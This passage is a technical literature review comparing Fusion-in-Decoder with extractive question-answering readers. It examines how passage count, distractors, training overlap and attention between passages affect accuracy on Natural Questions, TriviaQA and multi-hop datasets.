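None of this proves that FiD only selects. FiD might still gain more from each added passage than an extractive reader does, but showing that would require training and testing both kinds of reader on the same passages at every passage count. It would also help to test only questions whose first 10 passages already support the answer. On those questions, 90 more passages could still help a reader that pools or composes evidence, but they should not help one that only selects, and the added distractors may well lower its accuracy.

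### Training on 5 passages and testing on 100

For the passage-count curve, Izacard and Grave trained and tested FiD with the same number of passages, so the curve mixes the effect of reading more passages with the effect of training on more. To separate the two, they ran a second experiment in which they trained FiD with between 5 and 100 passages and always tested it with 100. They also trained each model that had used fewer than 100 passages for another 1,000 steps with 100. The table gives EM on the development sets.

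| Passages in training | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.8 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| Natural Questions, after 1,000 more steps | 45.0 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | – |
| TriviaQA | 58.1 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| TriviaQA, after 1,000 more steps | 64.2 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 | – |

Izacard and Grave presented this as a way to save computing time, since they could reach 46.0 on Natural Questions with 147 GPU hours instead of the 425 needed to train on 100 passages throughout. The result also bears on what FiD learns, because the extra steps recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on 5 passages: 7.2 of 8.7 points on Natural Questions and 6.1 of 6.6 on TriviaQA.

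The model could probably already find answers and had to adjust to a much larger and worse set of passages. The decoder attends to about 20 times as many tokens with 100 passages as with 5. Training data limited to the top 5 also includes few low-ranked passages, which are less likely to be useful.

But the repair is also compatible with FiD combining evidence across passages. FiD might have learned to connect two passages when it had only 5, and then needed practice at finding them among 100. The 1,000 steps may also have been enough for it to learn something new, since at the usual batch size of 64 they cover 64,000 questions, most of one pass through the Natural Questions training set.

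The table does show that long training on large sets of passages has a limited benefit. After fine-tuning on 100 passages, the model that started with 5 was 1.5 points behind the model trained on 100 throughout on Natural Questions, and 0.5 behind on TriviaQA. Some of that gap is probably noise, since on TriviaQA the fine-tuned model that started with 5 passages beat the one that started with 10. Any skill that FiD can learn only from extended training on 100 passages therefore adds little to its score on these benchmarks.

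### More documents at the same length

Language models that take all the passages in one prompt often get worse as the list grows. In *From Single- to Cross-Document* (2026), Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 were asked to order events by start or end time. Their accuracy rose with the first retrieved documents, then fell, then levelled off. The best number of documents seems to depend on the retriever. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that accuracy with BM25 kept improving up to five documents. With ColBERT, a much stronger retriever, accuracy was best at about three documents, and with the paper's own retriever at one or two. If the first document usually contains the answer, the others mostly add noise.

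An extra document can raise answer recall, but it also lengthens the prompt and may bring in a plausible wrong answer. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the number of documents. They used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset in which each question comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Between 2 and 4 paragraphs contain the needed facts, and the rest are distractors on related topics. They cut the set to 15, 10 and 8 paragraphs, and then to the supporting ones alone. To keep the prompt the same length each time, they extended the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages. The supporting facts were always present and stayed in similar positions.

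The tests covered a large and a small model from each of three families released in 2024: Llama-3.1, Qwen2 and Gemma-2. Most of them answered better with fewer documents, and F1 improved by 5 to 10 per cent on average. The effect was weaker in the small models. Qwen2 was an exception, scoring about the same at every document count and slightly higher at 8 and 10. Without any documents, all six models scored between 0.01 and 0.05, so they were not answering from memory.

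Every version contained all the evidence, so adding documents could not improve recall, and it did not raise accuracy. This fits the view that better recall drives the rising accuracy curves. We can't tell from this whether the models combined the supporting facts or found a shortcut.

It is less clear that the number of documents lowered performance. When Levy and colleagues removed a distractor, they replaced a passage retrieved as relevant with more text from pages already in the prompt, which may be easier to ignore. When they instead used randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the large models improved as the number of documents grew. The distractors therefore probably hurt performance because their content was related.

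*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by fixing both the number of passages and their length. Each prompt held one 50-word excerpt with the answer to a SQuAD question and 19 excerpts without it. In one condition, all 19 were top BM25 results for the question. In the other, 15 of them came from far down the ranking. Phi-2, a small language model, scored 52.5 EM with the answer excerpt alone, 24.5 with the 19 top-ranked distractors, and 30.5 with the weaker set. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.5, 22.0 and 26.5 in the same conditions, though its 4.5-point gain with the weaker set could be due to chance.

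Competition between passages therefore reduces accuracy on its own, but it explained only part of the drop in this test. With 80-word excerpts, Qwen's EM did not recover. Both models are very small by current standards, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger models.

Longer inputs can also lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. When the input was extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce the facts and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 per cent. Replacing the irrelevant text with blank space also lowered accuracy, although GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points. FiD may avoid some of this loss because its encoder never processes more than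 250 tokens at a time, which might be one reason its accuracy kept rising up to 100 passages.

### Recall when a question needs several facts

On multi-hop questions, a rise in accuracy with more passages is ambiguous even for a reader that combines evidence, because the reader must first receive every fact it needs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) measured how many chunks of text a system must retrieve to cover all the evidence as the searched text grows a hundredfold. The number grew moderately for questions that depend on one fact and much more sharply for those that depend on two. More passages could therefore help by completing the set of needed facts, by supplying the passage that contains the answer string, or both.

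*Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) partly separated these. Its system retrieved documents for multi-hop questions but could pass only 160 tokens of excerpts to the reader, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On HotpotQA, a dataset of such questions, the system sometimes retrieved all the supporting documents but removed the answer string when it shortened them. Exact match (EM) was 0.50 when the excerpts contained the answer string and 0.11 when they did not.

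On a second dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bala changed how the system chose excerpts. The reader then received text from more of the supporting documents (coverage rose by 5.4 percentage points), but the excerpts contained the answer string about as often as before, and F1 did not improve. The added excerpts mostly held connecting facts, like who won in the Ostrell Prize example. A reader that relied on those facts should have scored somewhat higher. But the increase in coverage was small, and the model was also small and may have been unable to use the facts even when it needed them.

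Some tasks require a model to use many items. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, asked sixteen language models for totals, such as the number of positive reviews in a list. They kept only items that every model could classify correctly on its own. With fewer than 50 items, the success rate averaged over models was above 60 per cent on seven of the eight tasks. All the models got noticeably worse above 200 items, and at 2,000 none reached 20 per cent. The number of items mattered more than the length of the text. GPT-5 did best, with 81.8 per cent across all list sizes. These results show that current models can take account of dozens of items in one prompt. But computing a total is close to pooling, since a program could classify each review separately and add up the results. Success on these tasks therefore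 does not show that a model can compose.

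## Single-passage extractive readers against multi-passage generative readers

The experiments in the last section varied the number of passages and mostly kept the reader fixed. Another approach is to give the same retrieved passages to two readers, one that processes them jointly and one that processes each alone. Two studies from 2021 did this with FiD and a strong extractive reader. Both found almost no difference on questions from Google searches, but their results on TriviaQA conflict.

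### The R2-D2 contest

Fajcik and colleagues gave both readers passages from the same DPR retriever. Their extractive reader uses ELECTRA-large, an encoder pretrained to detect which words in a text have been replaced. The FiD reader uses T5-large and processes 25 passages jointly. They estimate that the extractive system has 445 million parameters and the FiD system has 848 million.

The table gives EM on the test questions, with and without the reranker.

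| Reader and passages | NQ-Open | EfficientQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive, 128 in the retriever's order | 50.78 | 47.00 | 65.01 |
| FiD, 25 in the retriever's order | 49.92 | 44.83 | 65.38 |
| Extractive, 24 reranked | 50.72 | 47.56 | 65.46 |
| FiD, 25 reranked | 50.69 | 47.33 | 69.14 |

With reranked passages, the two readers' scores differ by one question out of 3,610 on NQ-Open and by four out of 1,800 on EfficientQA. On TriviaQA, FiD answered about 416 more of the 11,313 questions correctly.

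The reranked rows are the better comparison because both readers receive nearly the same passages. In the first two rows, the extractive reader receives five times as many as FiD, so the near-tie on TriviaQA probably hides an advantage for FiD. Reranking helped FiD much more than the extractive reader on TriviaQA, possibly in part because the extractive reader already scores each passage. When Fajcik and colleagues sorted the NQ-Open passages by that score, the first few contained the answer about as often as the reranker's first few, or more often.

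### What the near-ties imply

Fajcik and colleagues concluded that combining evidence is "either not learned or not necessary to perform well on these datasets". The scores better support the second explanation, that the questions don't require combining evidence, than the first, that FiD doesn't learn to do it.

A reader that only selects an answer from a single passage answered 1,831 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions correctly (50.7%), close to the 51.4 EM that Izacard and Grave's large FiD model reached with 100 passages. So a system can reach about that level without combining evidence across passages. Some of the 1,779 questions it missed may well need two passages, but the comparison would not reveal this if FiD fails on them too.

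Equal scores do not show that FiD failed to learn to combine evidence, or that combining it did not help. FiD could gain three points by combining passages and lose three because it sometimes garbles an answer that an extractive reader would copy correctly.

The training data gave FiD little reason to learn to combine passages, though. About three-quarters of the training questions in both datasets come with a "golden" passage, already identified as the source of the answer, and Fajcik and colleagues always included it in FiD's training input. Selecting that passage is usually enough to answer the question, so such examples probably won't teach FiD to combine passages. Testing it on more questions of the same kind can't show whether it would have learned to do so from questions that require it.

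### Explanations for the gap on TriviaQA

Fajcik and colleagues offer two possible explanations for FiD's lead on TriviaQA. The first is that trivia questions mention many entities and often require evidence from several passages, which the extractive reader is not designed to combine. The second is that the extractive reader was poorly tuned, because they reused the training settings from NQ-Open when a separate search would have taken too much compute.

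The first explanation depends on how many trivia questions need more than one passage. Joshi and colleagues found an average of 1.77 entities per question in a sample of 200. Of the 100 questions they examined with Wikipedia evidence, 40 per cent required information from more than one sentence. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) looked for the fewest sentences needed to answer each of 50 TriviaQA questions. One sentence was enough for 56 per cent of them, two were enough for another 28 per cent, and 4 per cent needed three or more. The documents did not answer the remaining 12 per cent.

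Both studies counted the sentences needed to answer each question, not the passages, and those sentences are often next to each other. One example from Joshi and colleagues asks who starred in and directed the 1993 film *A Bronx Tale*. One sentence of the evidence names Robert De Niro, and the next says that "the actor" starred in and directed the film. A 100-word passage would usually contain both. The share of questions that need two passages is therefore probably well below the 32 to 40 per cent that need several sentences. But FiD leads by only 3.7 points, so it would be enough if a few per cent of questions needed two passages, and samples of 50 or 100 are too small to rule that out.

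A third explanation, which the R2-D2 paper does not discuss, is that both readers receive the title of each passage's article but only FiD can copy an answer from it. The extractive reader must choose a span from the passage text. In the sample of 200 questions that Joshi and colleagues annotated, about 93 per cent of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. If the answer is "Brigham Young" and a passage from his article refers to him only as "he", FiD can take the name from the title, but the extractive reader can't get the answer from that passage.

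Free generation may also suit TriviaQA better than Natural Questions because TriviaQA has more accepted answers per question, 13.7 on average compared with 1.2. A generated answer with slightly different wording is therefore more likely to count as correct.

One of the R2-D2 experiments gives a rough estimate of how much the answer format matters. The extractive reader proposed a list of spans, and FiD chose the one it gave the highest probability. With reranked passages, this scored 68.01 on TriviaQA, compared with 65.46 for the extractive reader's own first choice and 69.14 for FiD's freely written answers. FiD therefore kept about 2.5 points of its 3.7-point lead when it could only pick from the extractive reader's list. Those 2.5 points come from questions where the extractive reader had listed the right answer but ranked a wrong one first. Being able to write any answer accounts for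 the other 1.1 points. On NQ-Open, the restriction raised FiD's score from 50.69 to 52.44.

So most of the TriviaQA gap comes from how the two readers rank the same candidates. FiD ranks them using all 25 passages, so it may be combining evidence, but it also has about twice as many parameters and different pretraining, which could also explain the gap.

### Questions that overlap with the training data

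Some of the difference might come from memory. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how much of each test set a model could answer by remembering its training data. They first checked automatically for test answers that also occur as training answers, and found them for 63.6 per cent of NQ-Open test questions and 71.7 per cent of TriviaQA test questions.

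To find repeated questions, annotators compared each of 1,000 test questions per dataset with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. About a third of the test questions had a duplicate in the training set (32.5 per cent in NQ-Open, 33.6 per cent in TriviaQA). Most duplicates differed by only a word or two. For example, in one pair about who played Pink in *The Wall*, only one question includes the name Pink Floyd.

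The test questions fall into three groups: those with a duplicate in the training data, those whose answer appears there without a duplicate question, and those whose answer is new. Comparing scores across these groups separates memory from reading quite sharply. A closed-book model based on BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder, scored 67.6 EM on the NQ-Open duplicates and 0.8 on questions with new answers. A program that returned the answer to the most similar training question beat this model overall on both datasets.

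Fajcik and colleagues report their reranked results for the same groups:

| Test questions | NQ-Open, extractive | NQ-Open, FiD | TriviaQA, extractive | TriviaQA, FiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate in training | 72.53 | 70.06 | 83.63 | 87.50 |
| Only the answer in training | 45.40 | 46.98 | 66.42 | 70.32 |
| No overlap | 35.11 | 34.04 | 39.46 | 44.83 |

On NQ-Open, the near-tie holds for questions with new answers, so it is not a side effect of memorised questions. On TriviaQA, FiD leads by 5.4 points on questions with new answers, so memory of training answers can't explain its whole advantage.

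However, FiD also leads by 3.9 points on the TriviaQA duplicates, which a model could answer from memory without combining any passages, though this lead is only 13 questions out of about 336. If FiD's advantage came from composition, we would expect it to be concentrated in questions that need composition. Its lead is roughly similar in all three groups, which looks more like a general weakness of this extractive reader, such as poor tuning or the rule about titles.

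With better pretraining, training and ranking, an extractive reader can match the original FiD on questions with new answers. In the overlap study, Lewis and colleagues compared the original FiD with DPR's extractive reader on NQ-Open. FiD's lead grew from 1.9 points on duplicates to 15.2 on questions with new answers, where it scored 34.5 and DPR's reader scored 19.3. This seemed to suggest that joint reading helps when a model can't rely on memorised answers, but the R2-D2 extractive reader, which also processes each passage alone, scored 35.1 on the questions with new answers.

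Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, divided new questions further. Questions in one group mention an entity that appears in no training question. Questions in another group, called compositional, recombine elements from several training questions. For example, "when is the next scandal episode coming out" is compositional because the training set has the same question about a different series. The term is unrelated to combining evidence across passages.

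On Natural Questions, FiD led the DPR reader by 14.1 points on compositional questions, 13.9 on questions with new entities and 7.5 on questions with a paraphrase in training. Scores were lower on new questions partly because DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer for only about 75 per cent of them, compared with 89.5 per cent of the paraphrased ones. Based on a further experiment, Liu and colleagues hypothesise that FiD trained on Natural Questions works much like a reranker and extracts its answer from the single most relevant document. If they are right, FiD mostly selects evidence on these questions rather than combining it, which would support the "not learned" half of the R2-D2 conclusion.

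### Other differences between the readers

Joint reading is only one of the differences between an ELECTRA extractive reader and a T5 version of FiD:

- **Pretraining:** the two models learned from different tasks and different text.
- **Size:** FiD has about twice as many parameters.
- **Number of passages:** the extractive reader trained on 128 passages per question and FiD on 25.
- **Training objective:** on TriviaQA, the extractive reader learned from every match with any accepted answer, while FiD learned to write only the one that a person had supplied.
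- **Answer format:** one reader copies a span and the other writes text.

*Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) compares extractive and generative readers built from the same pretrained model, either T5-base (223 million parameters) or BART-large (406 million). In the closest comparison, both readers keep the encoder and the decoder. The generative reader writes the answer, while the extractive reader uses the decoder's vectors to score every token of the context as a possible start or end of the answer. Both readers receive the same single context for each question, so neither has an advantage from reading several passages together.

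The table gives average F1 on six datasets. Luo and colleagues trained the readers either on one dataset at a time or on all six together.

| Pretrained model and training | Extractive | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| T5, one dataset at a time | 79.1 | 81.0 |
| T5, all six together | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| BART, one dataset at a time | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| BART, all six together | 77.6 | 78.6 |

With T5, the generative reader was better in both cases. With BART, it was 7 points worse than the extractive reader when trained on one dataset at a time, but better when trained on all six. So the choice of pretrained model and training data can determine which reader does better, even when both read the same text. On Natural Questions alone, the extractive BART reader scored 78.6 and the generative one 56.6. That 22-point gap is about six times FiD's lead on TriviaQA in the R2-D2 comparison.

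In the separate T5 scores, the extractive reader got 74.2 on TriviaQA and the generative reader got 79.6. On Natural Questions, they got 78.7 and 78.0. This is the same pattern as in R2-D2, a near-tie on search queries and a generative lead on trivia. Here both readers had equal access to the whole context, so something other than joint reading can produce the pattern.

The two TriviaQA results may have different causes. The TriviaQA contexts that Luo and colleagues used averaged 783 tokens, compared with 159 for Natural Questions. In a separate analysis of their readers trained on all six datasets, the generative readers did better when the question and context together exceeded 600 words, and the extractive readers did better below that. Length could therefore explain their TriviaQA result, but it is unlikely to explain the one in R2-D2, where the extractive reader processed only short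 passages. Luo and colleagues also used the same training settings for every model, with a single random seed, so some of the differences they found may reflect tuning, which is the second explanation Fajcik and colleagues gave for the R2-D2 result.

Answer format can also put generative readers at a disadvantage. T5's vocabulary lacks many accented letters, so the generative reader turned "Katyń Museum" into "Katy Museum", a mistake that an extractive reader avoids by copying the span. Only 1.4 per cent of the answers in the six datasets contain such rare characters. But the R2-D2 readers' scores on NQ-Open differed by only one question, so an effect of this size would have been enough to change which reader scored higher.

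Researchers can now control for pretraining much better than they could in 2021. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) released pairs of encoder-only and decoder-only models with the same training data, architecture and training recipe. Readers built from such a pair would match in size and training text, but they would still differ in how they produce an answer and in their training objective, since the encoder learns to fill in masked words and the decoder learns to predict the next word.

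### UnitedQA and the near-tie on TriviaQA

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2021) made almost the same comparison in *UnitedQA* at about the same time. They too used an ELECTRA-large extractive reader and a T5-large FiD, but gave both readers 100 passages and used no reranker. They trained each reader three times and reported the median test score.

| Reader | NQ-Open | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedQA extractive | 51.8 | 68.9 |
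| UnitedQA generative | 52.3 | 68.6 |
| R2-D2 extractive, reranked | 50.7 | 65.5 |
| R2-D2 FiD, reranked | 50.7 | 69.1 |

On TriviaQA, the generative readers in the two studies are half a point apart, while the UnitedQA extractive reader scores 3.4 points higher than the one in R2-D2. FiD's lead in R2-D2 therefore seems to come from a weak extractive reader. If readers that process passages separately could not answer many trivia questions, the UnitedQA extractive reader should also have scored below the generative reader.

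Its training probably made much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues combined two objectives. One compares spans across all passages and rewards only the most probable correct one, and the other adds up all the correct spans within each passage. They also added small random noise to the input vectors and penalised the model when its start and end probabilities changed as a result. In a smaller version of the reader, removing both the combined objective and the noise penalty lowered EM on the TriviaQA development questions from 65.4 to 61.2. This 4.2-point drop is slightly larger than FiD's lead in the R2-D2 comparison. Keeping the training methods but replacing ELECTRA with the older encoder BERT lowered the score to 62.2. Each of these changes had about as large an effect as the one Fajcik and colleagues were trying to explain, and neither involves reading passages jointly.

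The two studies are not fully comparable. For TriviaQA, Cheng and colleagues merged DPR and BM25 results, which may have made the questions easier for both of their readers. Their extractive reader also pools at test time, while the R2-D2 reader only selects. Trivia answers tend to occur in many passages, so pooling could explain some of the 3.4 points. It is unlikely to explain most of them, because summing added only 0.2 points for a well-trained model in the tests of maximum against sum described earlier.

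Which reader wins on NQ-Open also depends on whether the readers receive 20 or 100 passages. When Cheng and colleagues cut the input from 100 passages to 20, the extractive reader led on both datasets, scoring 49.8 against FiD's 49.3 on NQ-Open and 67.1 against 65.4 on TriviaQA. FiD gained more from the additional 80 passages, from which the researchers infer that it copes better with noise. But they had trained FiD on 100 passages per question and the extractive reader on 16, which may partly explain why FiD did worse with 20.

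The UnitedQA results, when split by overlap, give no sign that joint reading helps with new questions. On NQ-Open questions without overlap, the extractive reader scored 37.6 and the generative one 34.0. On the corresponding TriviaQA questions they scored 44.3 and 44.5, a generative lead of only 0.2 points, compared with FiD's 5.4-point lead in R2-D2. FiD may still combine evidence for some questions and lose about as many others for unrelated reasons, but a pooling reader that never processes two passages together can match its score on both datasets.

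### Joining the two readers

Extractive and generative readers score about the same but often give different answers. Cheng and colleagues trained three of each, all with about 52 EM on NQ-Open, and counted how often pairs of readers gave exactly the same answer. Two readers of the same kind agreed on more than half of the questions, while an extractive and a generative reader agreed on fewer than half.

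This makes a mixed pair more useful. Suppose each of two readers answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly. If both get the same 45 right, a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would get 55 right. If they have only 35 in common, it would get 65 right. No real rule is perfect, but a mixed pair allows a larger possible improvement over either reader alone.

Fajcik and colleagues measured the benefit on NQ-Open with smaller readers and no reranker. A single extractive reader scored 46.79 on average. Averaging the probabilities of two such readers, trained from different random starting points, gave 48.30, a gain of 1.51. Adding a third extractive reader raised the score only to 48.59. Combining one extractive and one generative reader gave 49.92, a gain of 3.13, even though the generative reader scored only 45.00 alone. The comparison slightly favours the mixed pair, because its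 combination rule used weights fitted on validation data, while the rule for two readers of the same type was a plain average.

UnitedQA combines one extractive and two generative readers by weighted vote. The extractive reader's answer has a weight of 0.6 and each generative reader's answer 0.4, so the extractive answer wins unless both generative readers agree on a different one. This ensemble scored 54.7 on NQ-Open and 70.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 52.4 and 69.6 for three extractive readers and 53.3 and 69.2 for three generative readers.

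A vote like this works because answers the readers agree on are more likely to be correct. On the EfficientQA questions, about 71 per cent of the answers that both kinds of reader gave were correct by automatic scoring. Cheng and colleagues checked 30 of the shared errors by hand and found that around 30 per cent were valid answers, such as "65" where the accepted answer was "65 years".

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of reader may use different reasoning strategies. Their different errors are compatible with that, since FiD might be right where the extractive reader is wrong because it connected two passages. But two extractive readers trained from different random starting points share their pretraining, size, objective and answer format, while an extractive and a generative reader differ in all of these, and any of these differences could make their errors less alike.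 The generative reader did relatively well on questions about time, and the extractive one did not. That could reflect better reasoning about dates, but the generative reader could also have learned how the annotators usually wrote dates, which affects the score because EM counts "2011" as wrong if the accepted answer is "15 July 2011".

R2-D2's use of FiD's scores does not settle the matter either. The full system can answer with either a span from the extractive reader, ranked with the help of FiD, or FiD's own generated answer. It used the generated answer for only 3.5 per cent of NQ-Open questions, compared with 26.6 per cent on TriviaQA, so on NQ-Open FiD contributed almost entirely by reordering spans that the extractive reader had already found. Each of those spans comes from a single passage, but choosing between them can require evidence from another passage, as it does with Harrowick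 and Port Casson in the Ostrell Prize example. FiD could be combining evidence in this way when it reorders the spans, or its scores could help only because it makes different errors from the extractive reader.

Neither study combined two single-passage readers with different pretraining, such as an ELECTRA reader and one built on T5's encoder. If such a pair gained about as much as the mixed pair, the benefit would not depend on joint reading.

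## The same model reading passages separately and together

An ELECTRA extractive reader and a T5 version of FiD differ in pretraining, size and answer format, any of which could cause a gap between them or hide one. A cleaner experiment keeps the model and the passages fixed and changes only whether one passage can affect how the model reads another.

Researchers can make this change during training or afterwards. They can train one copy of the model with the connection between passages and one without it, which shows how well the model performs when trained for each condition. Or they can cut the connection in a finished model at test time. This takes much less compute, but the model may then fail only because it was never trained to work without the connection. A large drop in performance after such a cut is therefore weak evidence that the model had been combining facts.

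### Adding attention between passages to an extractive reader

Kedia and colleagues trained an extractive reader with and without communication between passages. In their model, FiE, the passages exchange information through ten extra "global" tokens that attend to all of them. Without these tokens, the model is an ordinary single-passage reader built on ELECTRA. The tokens add about 10 per cent to the computation and hardly any parameters.

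FiE also has a new scoring rule, whose effect has to be separated from that of reading passages together. The usual rule multiplies separate start and end probabilities. If "Sauron" occurs twice in a passage, a long span from the first mention to the second can get a high score because its start and end are both probable. FiE instead joins the vectors of the first and last token, scores the span as a whole, and applies one softmax to all spans in all passages. It then pools the probabilities of identical strings.

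The table gives exact match (EM) on Natural Questions for the base-sized model with 100 passages.

| | Usual scoring | New scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Without global tokens | 45.7 | 48.0 |
| With global tokens | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The global tokens add 3.2 points under the usual rule and 6.9 under the new one. Kedia and colleagues think the two changes help each other because the new rule rewards the model in training for gathering support from several passages, which the global tokens make possible.

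In the large FiE model, global tokens raised EM from 50.7 to 58.4, a gain of about 278 of the 3,610 test questions. The lower score matches that of the R2-D2 extractive reader and is close to UnitedQA's 51.8. FiE's gain shows that joint reading can help considerably on these questions, although the near-ties in the last section, all at about the lower score, suggested it could help little. A FiD model with more than twice as many parameters and the same improved retriever scored 53.7.

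The single-passage version may have been weaker than it needed to be. Kedia and colleagues did not tune the training settings, and UnitedQA's extractive reader did slightly better than their single-passage version despite using an older retriever. Better training might have narrowed the gap, though 7.7 points is a lot to recover.

Two variants of the base model suggest that the gain depends on how much information can pass between passages, and not simply on the capacity that extra tokens add. In one, the ten global tokens could attend only to a single summary token per passage, and EM rose by just 2.0 points. The other added no tokens but let the summary tokens of all the passages attend to one another, and EM rose by 3.5 points.

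It is harder to establish what information passes between the passages. Kedia and colleagues compared the final vectors of the global tokens with those of all the passage tokens. The passage token closest to the global tokens was part of the correct answer in 49 per cent of test questions, and in 70 per cent of those the model got right. The reader seems to share a candidate answer across passages, so that each passage's spans can be scored in light of the best candidate found elsewhere. To compose the answer to the Ostrell Prize question, a reader would also have to share "Mira Tolland", which is not the answer. It might do so in an earlier layer, which a comparison of final vectors would miss.

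The largest gain was 11.1 points, in a BERT model with only 4 million parameters, which reached 26.0 EM. A model that small is unlikely to be linking facts across passages, and more likely benefits from comparing candidates or learning which passages to ignore. The questions in Natural Questions were also not written to require two passages, and Kedia and colleagues did not report the effect of the global tokens on any dataset whose questions were. Their experiment is good evidence that joint reading improves accuracy, but it does not show whether the improvement involves composition.

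### Adding fusion to a system that already has it

FiE was built on a model with no connection between passages. *M3* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) started from FiD, whose decoder already attends to all the passages, and added a second connection between them in the encoder.

FiD encodes the question again with each passage, so with 100 passages, each word of the question has 100 different vectors, each influenced by one passage. M3 lets these 100 vectors attend to one another, then lets each passage's tokens attend to the updated question. By default it does this twice.

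On Natural Questions, a base-sized FiD scored 50.1 EM, and adding encoder fusion raised this to 50.6, a difference of 18 questions. Training the model to extract answers as well as generate them added another 1.1 points, more than two-thirds of M3's total gain. The gain from fusion is also smaller than the 1.1-point range Wen and colleagues found when they varied how many times the full model repeated the exchange: EM was 50.6 with one round, 51.7 with two and 50.9 with four.

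M3 and FiE both read 100 passages from the same retriever, so comparing them is informative. Attention between passages in the encoder added 3 to 7 points in FiE, where nothing else combines the passages, and half a point in M3, where a decoder already does. The simplest explanation is that FiD's decoder does much of what the global tokens do in FiE. That would count against the "not learned" half of the R2-D2 conclusion, if learning to combine evidence includes learning to compare candidates. But the two models also differ in pretraining and in how they exchange information between passages, so M3's method may simply be less effective.

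Fajcik and colleagues tried joint reading earlier in the pipeline, when reranking passages. Their final reranker scores each passage alone, but they first built one from Longformer, an encoder designed for long inputs. They shuffled the passages, joined them into one text and scored each passage from the vector of its first token, so its score could depend on the other passages. The table shows the EM of the readers that received the reranked passages.

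| Reader | Reranker input | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | EfficientQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | All passages (Longformer) | 50.86 | 65.41 | 47.67 |
| Extractive | One passage (RoBERTa) | 50.72 | 65.46 | 47.56 |
| FiD | All passages (Longformer) | 51.50 | 68.85 | 47.33 |
| FiD | One passage (RoBERTa) | 50.69 | 69.14 | 47.33 |

The only sizeable difference is 0.81 points in favour of the joint reranker, for FiD on the NQ-Open test questions. On the development questions, the joint reranker was 0.06 points behind. Fajcik and colleagues saw no significant benefit and chose the simpler model.

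The result is only weak evidence against joint reading. Longformer and RoBERTa are different encoders, so this is only roughly a test of the same model reading passages together and separately. The reranker also only has to get a useful passage into the first 24 or 25 that go to the readers, so a moderately better ordering could easily leave EM unchanged. And for most search queries, a model can recognise a passage that answers the question without reading the others. A joint reranker should help more with questions like the one on the Ostrell Prize, where a passage's relevance depends on another passage.

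### Language models with separately stored passages

For current language models, the best evidence comes from work on making them faster. When a model processes a prompt, it computes two vectors for each token in each layer, a key and a value, which later tokens attend to. The stored vectors are called the KV cache. Reusing a document's cache for later questions saves time, but the vectors depend on all the text before the document, and in retrieval that text is different nearly every time. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites a production service in which caches that need identical preceding text could serve only 8 per cent of requests.

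One solution is to process each document as though nothing came before it. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) describes this method, called block attention. The system encodes every block of the prompt except the last separately, adjusts each token's position to match its place in the full prompt, and joins the stored vectors. The last block, usually the question, then attends to the whole prompt.

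Because of this last step, block attention does not turn the model into a single-passage reader. The passages can't affect one another's vectors, but the question and the answer can draw on all of them, as FiD's decoder does. These experiments therefore remove early combination but not late combination, so a model that stays accurate may still be combining evidence.

Ma, Wang and Lan (2024), in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They measured accuracy on two multi-hop datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, and on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They counted an output as correct if it contained any accepted answer, and outputs could be up to 200 tokens long.

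| Training and reading mode | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with full attention | 73.2 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| No training for separate passages, tested with them | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 66.5 |
| Trained both ways, tested with separate passages | 72.2 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 75.1 |
| Trained both ways, tested with full attention | 73.6 | 75.2 | 62.2 | 76.2 |

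Without any adaptation, the model scored 30 to 33 points lower on the multi-hop questions and 9 to 13 points lower on the others when it encoded passages separately. (The paper is inconsistent about which model the second row started from. If it was the one without retrieval training, the drops were 19 to 26 points and 9 to 10 points, respectively.) Two older methods for processing passages in parallel scored lower still on all four datasets, and they too lost far more on the multi-hop questions than on the others.

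The third row of the table casts doubt on the idea that multi-hop questions need passages to attend to one another. Ma and colleagues trained the model on general instructions and on 20,000 retrieval examples, processing each example once with full attention and once with separate passages. After about 800 training steps, the model had regained nearly all the lost accuracy, although the passages still could not attend to one another. Most of the original loss must therefore have come from the unfamiliar input. The large drop on single-hop questions also suggests this, since one passage is usually enough to answer them.

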